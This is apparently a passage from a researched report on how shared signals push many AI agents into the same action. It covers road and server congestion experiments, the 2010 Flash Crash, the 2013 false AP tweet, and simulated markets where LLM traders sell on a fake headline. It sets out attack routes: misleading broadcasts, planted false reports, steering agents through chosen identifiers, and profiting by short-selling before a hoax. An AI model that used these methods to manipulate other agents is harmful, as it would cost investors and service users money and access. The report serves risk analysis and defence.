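*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a broadcast attack. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, chose between two identical roads every day for 60 simulated days. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent saw its own last five trips. The researchers changed only the daily message all the agents received.

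| Daily message | Average trip | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost everyone switches road every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | Smaller swings from road to road |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 64 minutes | Close to an even split |
| The tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% stay on one road |

The warning made agents expect a rush to the almost empty road, so they avoided it and the rush never came. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, a driver in the jam spent 95 minutes on a trip that would have taken 26 on the other road. The jam was therefore not a Nash equilibrium, yet it persisted when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days. If a repeated message can keep agents in a state that each would gain by leaving, an attacker may not need the "destructive equilibrium" described in *AI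 Agent Traps*.

Correcting the message didn't help immediately either. When the researchers replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times on day 31, at least 96% of the agents chose the empty road, so the jam moved there. Trips shortened to about 70 minutes over the following days.

People handled the same warning far better. Twelve groups of 20 paid volunteers averaged about 62 minutes, whether they saw travel times or the tip with the warning. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning. Some people nearly always followed the tip and others nearly always avoided it, so their habits roughly cancelled out, whereas 98 of the 100 agents followed it less than 10% of the time. The variety in people's habits is a plausible reason they did better, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

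In mixed groups, people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' 80. If real agents behaved this way, a misleading broadcast would mainly delay those who had let an agent choose their route.

The effect varied widely by model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither got stuck on one road. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering cut its average trip under the warning from 92 minutes to 70–75. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, got stuck at its default reasoning setting even with the tip alone. Neither newer models nor more reasoning reliably solves the problem, then. Every prompt also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which probably encouraged this second-guessing.

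The format of a message can matter as much as its content. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 17 agents on a circle read a description of one another's positions and chose to move forward, move back or stay. GPT-5.4 mini agents gathered at one point in all 12 runs that used a numerical summary and in none of those that used a histogram. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did the opposite when each move carried them further, gathering in every run with the histogram and in none with the summary. The agents had no goal and nothing to compete for, so this does not show congestion, but it suggests that a message designed to align one company's agents may not align another's.

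### True news can cause crowding too

Accurate information can also send too many agents to one place. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to complete on either of two servers. Server A broke down and recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. In the key test, nine agents had one last chance to submit their jobs. Server A could now complete six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish eight at most.

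When agents saw a record of a successful job on A, four of the five models sent nearly every request there. They completed about six jobs and left B idle. If the agents had chosen independently, with a 74% chance of picking A, they would have completed 7.4 on average. Each agent was right that A worked, but with all the others on A, its chance there was only six in nine, while B would certainly have accepted it. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent most requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs.

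Sharing the record helped GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, which completed 6.0 jobs with it and only 2.1 without it. In other versions of the test, with fewer jobs or another chance to submit them, sending every agent to A did no harm because all the jobs still got done. Acting alike is a problem only if the agents together give the chosen resource more work than it can handle in time.

Telling two of the models how many agents were competing did not reliably spread them out. Random numbers helped more, but only when they differed between agents. With a different number in each agent's prompt, Sol and Gemini both completed 7.25 jobs on average. When all nine agents saw the same number, they completed 5.1 and 5.5 respectively. The researchers used the same prompts in both conditions and changed only how they grouped the agents, so the difference must come from sharing an input. The numbers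 barely affected two other models.

### When agents turn a shared label into a choice

Agents can appear to choose at random while following a fixed rule. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this in groups of four whose shared goal was for one third of agents to participate in an activity. Each prompt could include an identifier, a long string of digits and letters of the kind software uses to label records. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved as if they converted the identifier to a fraction between 0 and 1 and participated if the fraction was below one third.

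This rule works well if every agent has its own random identifier. When all four agents had the same identifier, 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's chose unanimously, compared with about 20% for independent agents that participated equally often. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced these figures only to 61% and 69%.

Even different identifiers could lead agents to the same choice. One common type begins with its creation time, so its value is currently very small when read as a fraction. Agents with such identifiers participated at least 93% of the time, although the target was one third. An attacker who could choose the identifiers might steer agents without writing anything that looks like an instruction or a false report. Buying agents from two companies might not help, because Sol and the Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier more than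 90% of the time. But the researchers didn't test groups that mixed models, or attacks in which someone chose identifiers to exploit the rule.

### From accidental crowding to an attack

None of these experiments included an attacker. The researchers wrote the messages and delivered them to agents that had no other source to check. A saboteur might send the same warning used in the road experiment, but would also have to get it into a channel that most of the agents read and trust.

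The road experiment gives a rough idea of how many agents the message would have to reach to cause harm. In groups of 20, Ezaki and colleagues sent the tip and warning to some agents and ordinary travel times to the rest. Warning five agents shortened the average trip from 71 minutes to 65, because those five avoided the road that the others were crowding onto, so an attacker who reached only five would have improved traffic. The average trip took 69 minutes when ten agents were warned, 80 when 15 were, and 95 when all 20 were.

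Agents can also overuse a resource without any misleading signal. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, list this as "competitive resource overreach" among the 15 risks they simulated. In another experiment, agents competed for cheap computing time and could pay a fee to move up the queue. Two agents could end up speeding each other's jobs through without having agreed to, while the rest waited. Huang and colleagues found that warnings to behave fairly were often not enough unless the system enforced the rule.

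To identify an attack that uses a shared signal to cause congestion outside the laboratory, an investigator would need records showing that many agents saw the same message shortly before traffic surged, and that agents which hadn't seen it behaved normally. Heavy traffic from AI agents or crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) would not be enough by itself, because a website can also fail when one company's crawler requests too many pages or when thousands of unrelated agents happen to need it.

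## What happened in the 2010 Flash Crash, and how does a cascade grow?

Congestion mostly harms the agents that crowd together, but a cascade can spread much further because each agent's reaction becomes a signal to others. The best-documented cascade among automated traders is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market fell about 5% in five minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour.

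### The afternoon of 6 May

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It centres on E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000.

Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. Orders waiting to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by the SEC adviser who led the investigation.

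At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It finished in 19 minutes. The same company had needed more than five hours to sell that many before, using programs that also took account of price and time.

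High-frequency traders, firms whose software trades very rapidly and rarely holds much for long, bought some of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. The price of the E-mini fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:45.

With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, about 1% of the morning's level.

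At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

Many individual shares had not yet reached their lowest prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its price before the drop, and most shares were trading at sensible prices again.

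Berman's team asked trading firms why they had stopped buying. Many had hit their own limits on risk or losses. Others could not tell whether prices were really falling that fast or their data was faulty. They couldn't trade on faulty data, and they didn't necessarily want to trade if the prices were real. Shares in the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble were down 23% one minute and 36% the next, because nobody in the market would put up about $25 million to buy them at the first price. Each firm had a good reason to stop buying, but together they removed the buyers that all of them relied on.

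### Who or what caused it?

The official account attributes the crash to thin markets and a sell program that ignored price. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

The timing supports this. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and about 40,000 in the six minutes after it, so it sold more than twice as fast while the market was recovering as while the market was falling. Heavy selling alone was not enough to push prices down; it also mattered whether there were buyers. People disagree about how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that none of the program's orders would execute immediately, while the researchers Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half were market orders, which do.

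*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines what the high-frequency traders did, using a record of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, with the account on each side. It classifies 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, based on their behaviour before the crash. On 6 May these accounts took part in about 29% of trading, slightly less than usual.

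The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. While prices fell, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues also measured, second by second, how the high-frequency traders' holdings moved with the price, and found no significant change in the pattern during the fall. The pattern did change for slower market makers, who also buy and resell throughout the day.

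This is evidence against the story that high-frequency traders suddenly panicked in the futures market, but it doesn't show that they were harmless. Even on normal days, they tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell, and shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped further. This habit may do much more damage when there are hardly any buyers than in a market full of them. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The published version avoids claims about cause because prices and holdings affect each other.

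It is also only partly independent of the official account, which drew on an early version of the same research. Berman's evidence from the stock market is less favourable to high-frequency traders, who became net sellers in the 15 minutes before 2:45, as the market as a whole did, and then cut their activity sharply.

### The spoofer

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. A spoofer places large orders and cancels them before they execute. If these are sell orders, other traders see more supply than really exists and lower their own prices.

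The CFTC's complaint against him (2015) alleged that his software had put almost $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini for more than two hours before the crash. Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015) reports that his orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders at the time. According to a passage from the criminal case that Themis Trading quotes, he changed orders for more than 20 million contracts that day, more than the rest of the market combined.

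The regulator made only a modest claim about the crash itself, that Sarao's orders contributed to an imbalance between buy and sell orders, which contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. The criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, likewise calls the imbalance one cause among others. Sarao later admitted his part in the imbalance and agreed to a court order to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). His admission is good evidence that he spoofed, but no trial tested whether the market would have crashed without him.

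The timing raises a problem for the case against him. According to the complaint, his software ran until 1:40 p.m., which seems to be Chicago time, an hour behind New York. If so, it stopped at about 2:40 p.m. in New York, just before the steepest part of the fall. His orders could have driven buyers away earlier, but the software was no longer adding to the apparent selling when prices fell fastest.

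Professors Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin studied the full record of orders to the millisecond, including orders that never executed. FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* reports that they found it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's spoofing could have caused the crash, and that they backed the official explanation.

Sarao also spoofed on many other days. He admitted to manipulating the price on at least 12 days and trying to do so tens of thousands of times, according to the CFTC (2016). This pattern shows that spoofing alone wasn't enough to cause a crash, but it may have made one worse on a day when buyers were already leaving. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* argues from the same pattern that his conduct was a habit and not the cause of the crash, which is more than the evidence shows.

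Sarao's absence from the official account does not clear him. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist at the time, told Treasury & Risk that investigators had every order but did not look for spoofing. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have seen spoofing, because their data covered only completed trades. The evidence best supports the official explanation, with Sarao as a possible minor contributor. He wanted to move the price enough to profit, but there is no evidence that he or anyone else planned a crash.

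### How one action becomes ten

The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further actions that one action directly sets off. Suppose n is 0.5. One sale triggers half a sale on average, which triggers a quarter of a sale, and so on. To find the total, T, count the first sale, then add the n sales it triggers, each of which starts a chain just like the original:

T = 1 + nT, so T = 1/(1−n)

| Branching ratio | Average total actions from one initial action |
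|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 | no limit |

The average total rises slowly at first, then very quickly as n approaches 1. Raising n from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half an action, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. If n is above 1, a chain can keep growing until the traders run out of money or contracts, or something else stops it.

These are averages, and individual chains vary widely. If n is 0.9 and the triggered actions occur independently, about 41% of initial actions trigger nothing, while a few set off hundreds of others. A market can therefore absorb many shocks and still be close to a large cascade.

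The sell program of 6 May shows where such a ratio might come from. It sold 9% of the previous minute's volume, and that volume included contracts that traders were passing among themselves. Suppose each contract it sold changed hands five times within a minute. That would add five contracts to the volume, and the program would sell another 0.45 in response, so n would be 0.45 for this loop alone. With ten changes of hands, n would be 0.9. The actual number of changes of hands is unknown, and the program would have stopped at 75,000 contracts regardless. The example shows how a rule meant to keep a sale in step with the market can speed up the sale when most of the volume comes from traders reselling the contracts already sold.

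The value of n also changes during a crash. When buyers leave, each sale moves the price further, which trips more limits and triggers more sales.

Estimates of n in the E-mini market conflict. *Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) estimated that n rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 after 2007. *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) used a model that allowed past trades to have longer-lasting effects and found that n was close to 1 throughout. Much of the apparent rise may come from the choice of model, so a published value of n is not a reliable measure of how close a market is to crashing.

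The similarity between agents affects cascades in ways that n alone does not measure. Suppose ten agents see each action and each has a 9% chance of reacting, so n is 0.9. If they react independently, at least one reacts 61% of the time. If they are identical, all ten react 9% of the time and none reacts otherwise. The average is the same, but identical agents react less often and in larger numbers. If an attacker finds a message that all ten react to, and their actions then provoke the same response in others, the ratio for that attack is 10 rather than 0.9.

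### Networks that absorb small shocks and spread large ones

How a cascade grows also depends on who is connected to whom. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that a dense network of loans between banks makes the system safer when losses are small and more dangerous when they are large.

In this example, each of ten banks can lose 10 before it fails. When a bank loses more than that, the other banks in its group, which have lent to it, split the excess equally. The table shows how many banks fail after one of them takes a loss.

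| | Loss of 60 | Loss of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten banks linked | 1 fails | 10 fail |
| Two separate groups of five | 5 fail | 5 fail |

A loss of 60 leaves an excess of 50. Nine other banks can share that at about 5.6 each, but four other banks would have to take 12.5 each, which is more than they can absorb. A loss of 150 leaves an excess of 140. All ten banks then fail if they are linked, while splitting them into two separate groups of five saves half.

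Networks with this property are "robust yet fragile", and their record in ordinary times is a poor guide to how they will handle a large shock. Gai, Haldane and Kapadia (2011), in *Complexity, Concentration and Contagion*, modelled a similar process, closer to what happened on 6 May. In their model, a bank short of cash stops lending to other banks, which then run short and stop lending too. This withdrawal can spread even when every bank is solvent. The contagion could be worse in networks that are more complex or are concentrated on a few large banks.

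The firms that traded futures against shares were one such link. On an ordinary day, they let buyers in the stock market help absorb a large sale of futures. On 6 May, the sale was too big for the buyers in either market, and the firms' trading spread the fall in prices from futures to shares. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to nuclear power plants, where parts interact in complex ways and there is little time to intervene.

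### The false tweet of April 2013

Unlike the Flash Crash, the market drop of 23 April 2013 began with a false message planted by attackers. Hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell about 1% within minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in value. Prices recovered within a few more minutes, after the agency and the White House denied the report. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility.

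This is the clearest real case of the planted signal that *AI Agent Traps* describes, but there is little evidence about who traded on it. The speed of the fall suggests that software sold first, and some firms were already using programs that scanned news and Twitter. But people also read the tweet, and programs that read no news may have sold because prices were falling. Nobody has published account-by-account records like those for 6 May 2010, so we can't tell how much each group contributed.

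The damage was also much smaller than in the Flash Crash. The hackers could choose the timing and the message, but traders could check the claim within minutes, and the market was not already running out of buyers. There is no public evidence that the hackers traded on the hoax.

### From trading programs to AI agents

The Flash Crash is a weak example of the danger of identical agents, because the mutual fund's program, the high-frequency traders, the market makers and the firms that traded between markets all followed different strategies. Contracts could change hands so rapidly only because some traders were buying while others sold. If every trader had been a copy of the same seller, trading volume would have collapsed instead of soaring.

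The traders watched the same prices and reacted at similar speeds. Many also had safeguards that made them stop trading when prices moved too fast, but these took effect at different times and in different ways. Berman considers this lack of coordination one of the main problems that afternoon. More uniform safeguards might have helped, which is one reason regulators introduced market-wide rules for pausing trading in individual shares.

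The number of agents matters less than how much trading depends on them. In the E-mini market, 16 of more than 15,000 accounts took part in nearly a third of trading. More than 150,000 Robinhood accounts for AI agents could have less effect than a few large firms that run similar models, if other traders rely on those firms to buy when everyone else is selling.

Several features of the 2010 crash carry over to AI agents. An agent can faithfully follow a badly designed instruction, as the sell program did. It can also treat other agents' reactions as new information about the world. And it may have to decide, as trading firms did that afternoon, whether to trust a shocking price or assume the data is wrong.

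A language model, however, usually takes seconds to reach a decision, far too slow to pass contracts around as the high-frequency traders did. A cascade among such agents would therefore probably unfold more slowly and give people more time to step in. Language models also read text, so attackers can reach them in many more ways than through prices alone. But an agent that reads can also check a report against other sources, which a program reacting only to prices cannot do. We cannot tell from the events of 2010 whether agents actually do this, but simulations of AI traders offer some evidence.

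An attacker relying on public data would also have had trouble telling when the market was fragile. Until well into the afternoon of 6 May, the number of buy orders close to the current price looked normal. The shortage was further from that price, and the exchange showed traders only the ten nearest price levels on each side. But an attacker who can easily send many false signals doesn't need to know in advance which day the market will be fragile. Sarao tried to move the price tens of thousands of times, including on 6 May.

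## Can one false report crash a market of AI traders?

One false report can crash a simulated market with only a few hundred AI traders. Two studies from September 2026 gave false information to language-model traders in artificial markets, similar to the planted headline that Franklin and colleagues imagine an attacker using. The results depend heavily on who else is trading, which the researchers chose.

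### How a simulated market works

The researchers first choose a true value for the asset, called its fundamental value. Nobody can observe this value in a real market, but in a simulation researchers can measure how far the price is from it at every moment.

They then add four kinds of traders. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Value traders buy when the price is below the true value and sell when it is above, which pulls the price back toward that value. A market maker offers to trade with anyone, buying for slightly less than it sells for. AI traders read a description of the market and answer with an order.

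Finally, a rule turns orders into prices. Each share of net selling lowers the price by an amount called the price impact. If the impact is $0.0004 and traders sell 5,000 more shares than they buy, the price falls by $2. The impact is larger in a thin market, where few people are waiting to trade.

### Accurate estimates and misleading commentary

Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in one asset. The asset's true value began at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the run and dropped to $90 after two thirds. Each AI trader saw the current price, recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. The researchers raised the AI traders' share of the market in steps from zero to 100%, and the other traders were noise traders. All the AI traders in a market used the same model, which was Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small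 Gemini model. The researchers ran each setting five times with different random seeds.

The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. In markets with only AI traders, the average error was $1.33 for Gemini, $1.69 for Haiku and $2.10 for Sonnet. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively, ordering about 1.5 shares for each dollar of mispricing, compared with about 1.15 for Sonnet. The result shows that a crowd of identical agents can make a market more accurate, although beating noise traders is easy for anyone with a good estimate of the true value.

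In a second experiment, the researchers also gave every agent eight comments per round. Each contained a claim that the estimate was 25–30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower figure. A comparison group received eight neutral comments with no consistent direction. This time the researchers used three seeds per setting.

With neutral comments, every order the AI traders placed pushed the price towards the true value. With misleading comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. The pricing error grew with the share of AI traders, and in markets with only AI traders it reached five to seven times the error in markets with only noise traders.

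Agents that completely accept a false claim can still score near 50%, so such a score doesn't mean that they were guessing. Suppose the true value is $100, the agents believe the commentary, and the price settles around $75. They will buy about as often as they sell. Every purchase counts as a move in the right direction because the price is too low, so about half of their orders will count as right.

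The size of the error is harder to explain. If noise traders had left the price near $100 throughout, their average error would have been about $10. An error five to seven times as large would be $50 to $70, but agents that simply believed the commentary should have been wrong by about $31 at most. Either the agents kept selling far below the value the commentary implied, or the noise traders' error was smaller than this rough estimate.

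The experiment's conditions were also harsh. The false comments were unanimous and continued for all 100 rounds, which is more like a long propaganda campaign than a single false report. The only traders with any information about the true value were the ones reading the comments, so nobody was left to bet against those traders. Each market ran a single model, so the experiment can't show how the correlation between different models, which Ross and colleagues measured separately, would affect prices.

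### Do the models believe a fake headline?

Wang and Saxena first tested individual decisions by giving GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a description of a stock and a position of 300 shares, and asking each model for one order to buy, sell or hold. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Replacing the investigation with a resignation or a weaker profit forecast made little difference to DeepSeek or Luna, the two models tested on this. A longer prompt in which analysts and a risk manager advised the trader also made little difference.

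The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The oldest dates from 2000, when a news wire distributed a fake press release about Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment. The company lost $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. For the replay, they substituted the name of the stock the model held. The table shows how often each model sold.

| False report | DeepSeek | Gemini | Luna |
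|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013, without Obama's name | 99% | 96% | under 4% |
| Explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | 99% | 90% | under 4% |
| Fake tweet from the drug company Eli Lilly, 2022 | 25% | 97% | 0% |

Luna almost always held its shares after the two shocking claims, the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report, and nearly all of its answers cited the need for confirmation. But the Emulex release, which looked like ordinary company news, fooled it every time.

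Old hoaxes make a poor test because a model may have seen them in training. When the tweet kept Obama's name, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. When "the President" replaced the name, it sold 96% of the time. Gemini had apparently recognised a famous event from its training data and was no better at judging a new claim.

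The models had to answer with an order and couldn't look anything up. An agent with web search might check the report first, as Luna's answers suggest it should. The results show how these models respond to an unverified report, but they don't measure how often a deployed agent would fail to check one.

### How 400 sales become a crash

Wang and Saxena then put these decisions into a simulated market that ran for one hour in one-second steps. The true value stayed at $100. Each agent held 300 shares, decided once every 240 seconds and sold with the probability measured for its model. They chose 240 seconds because TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, took at least that long to reach a decision.

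A fall of at least 5% counted as a flash crash. Without AI agents, the fake SEC headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever model the agents used.

Four hundred agents hold 120,000 shares. When an ordinary selling program sold that many over ten minutes, the price fell by 2.6%. When the agents sold theirs after the headline, it fell by about 9.6%. The difference comes mostly from speed. Value traders in this market buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100, so steady selling lowers the price until they are buying as fast as the others are selling:

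Fall in price = shares sold per second / 80

The program sold 200 shares a second, for which the formula gives a fall of $2.50, very close to the simulated result. If the agents sell everything within one 240-second cycle, they sell 500 a second, and the formula gives $6.25. The rest of the fall probably comes from orders that arrive in bunches and from price impact, which Wang and Saxena allowed to grow up to fivefold as prices became more volatile. When they kept the impact constant, 200 agents never caused a crash and 400 always did. This matches the formula, which gives a fall of $3.13 for 200 agents, below the 5% threshold, and $6.25 for 400, above it.

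Like the broadcast about the free server, the headline caused harm by making every agent more likely to take the same action. The agents did not have to behave identically to crash the market. Each one decided independently after seeing the headline, and Luna's agents ignored it about a quarter of the time, yet they caused nearly as many crashes as DeepSeek's. A mix of 200 agents from all three models still crashed the market in 92% of runs, because all three models usually sold.

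Timing mattered much more. In the main experiment, every agent sold its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. When each agent had its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders, doubling the number of value traders, and sending the headline to only half of the agents each prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

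The first simulations used probabilities from earlier answers, so Wang and Saxena also ran a check in which Luna made every decision live for ten minutes after the headline. It based these decisions on prices that its own agents had already moved. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five runs with 400, as often as before.

The price recovered within minutes, once value traders had bought the cheap shares, but the agents' owners did not get their money back. With 400 agents, they lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings compared with investors who had kept their shares. An attacker who had sold borrowed shares before posting the headline could buy them back at the lowest price and keep the difference.

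True news could cause similar damage. When the company's value really fell by 8%, the agents pushed the price about 10% below that new value. Checking whether a report is true therefore wouldn't stop agents from overreacting to it.

### Crashes without an attacker

The agents could also make a crash worse when nobody had planted a false report. The table shows the average deepest fall in price after each of three shocks. Wang and Saxena designed the last, a larger selling program, to produce a crash about as deep as the one in 2010.

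| Agents in the market | Fake headline | Ordinary selling program | Crash like 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Gemini | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

DeepSeek agents nearly doubled the depth of the largest crash because they tended to sell after losing money. When the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and the agent's position was already down 3%, DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases. Those sales lowered the price further and put other agents in the same situation. A price fall alone never made Luna sell, so it didn't set off further sales in this way. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

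A model can therefore be dangerous in one kind of crash and harmless in another. Luna's agents could start a crash by believing a headline, but they couldn't amplify one that began with falling prices. An attacker could set off DeepSeek's agents with enough real selling and wouldn't need a false report.

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Wang and Saxena estimated each model's probability of selling in a given situation from nine answers. When they redrew those answers at random to test the effect of chance, the 17.3% figure stayed between about 16% and 18%. But the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the ordinary selling program into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%, so we can learn almost nothing from that result.

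The largest crash deepened from 17.3% to 35.9% when DeepSeek agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240, because they could sell while the price was still falling. The slowness of today's language models therefore made the cascade smaller in this market.

### What the simulated markets leave out

The two studies agree because they share a basic design. In both, false information pushes nearly all the agents in one direction, and the damage depends on how much of the rest of the market can trade the other way. Ross and colleagues included no traders who could do this, while Wang and Saxena included value traders, who lost control of the price for a few minutes and then restored it.

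Neither study shows how often real traders would receive the same report, believe it and hold the same stock at the same time, because the researchers set up all of those conditions themselves. They also left out most of the variety in a real market, where pension funds, index funds, high-frequency traders and people with their own opinions trade alongside AI agents, and where anyone who realises a headline is false can profit by buying.

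The simulations could be too alarming or too reassuring. Simulated value traders always know the true value, and they never run out of money or lose their nerve. Real buyers withdrew on 6 May 2010, but prices recovered quickly after the false White House tweet of 2013. A hoax about a large, well-known company might meet far more resistance than the simulations allow for, while one about a small company might meet less if traders are already nervous.

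*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such assumptions matter. The researchers simulated Bitcoin futures trading among four kinds of trader: those who followed the trend, those who bought after large falls, those who traded at random, and market makers who stopped trading when prices became too volatile. Under the same market rules, 0.8% of runs crashed when the researchers drew the traders' habits from broad ranges, and 17.6% crashed when they used habits that a language model had suggested after seeing data from real crashes. They limit their claims about causes to the simulator, and the same caution applies to the two markets of AI traders.

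Most other research on AI trading can't fill the gap. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies, 80 of which tested a system that made trading decisions, whether on past data, in a simulation or in a live market. Only 47 of the 80 explicitly accounted for trading costs. Tests on past data also have a more basic limitation, because the prices are already recorded and the agent's orders can't move them. An agent could do very well in such a test and still help cause a crash when thousands of copies trade together.

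### Agents with real money

Ordinary investors can already let AI agents trade for them. Robinhood began offering this in late May 2026 (Roberts, *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents*, 2026). Customers connect an agent of their choice to a separate account, and the agent can use only the money they deposit there (Bloomberg Government, *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards*, 2026). The agent can trade without asking them to approve each order.

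The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers in total. By September, the number of accounts had passed 150,000. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists Webull, Public.com and eToro among the platforms with related services. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced its own version in June.

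Wang and Saxena use the Robinhood figure to suggest that a crash would not need many agents. In a market five times deeper than their main one, 1,500 agents, or about 1% of those Robinhood accounts, were enough. This comparison makes the attack look easier than it would be. Each simulated agent held $30,000 of the same stock, so 1,500 of them held $45 million. If real agents held $3,000 of it each, an attack would need at least 15,000 accounts, one in ten, all owning that stock and reading the false report within a few minutes. That many agents might own a popular stock, but its market would probably also be much deeper. No public figures show which stocks these agents hold.

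Professional trading firms have far more money, but they seem more cautious. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that they mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she warned that this could change quickly.

### What officials have said

In *Agents of change*, a speech at a central banking conference on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that AI agents could amplify volatility when markets are under stress if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank warned of agents triggering a "market meltdown", which is stronger than what she said. Breeden used the phrase only when asking whether markets need a way to limit or stop trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown".

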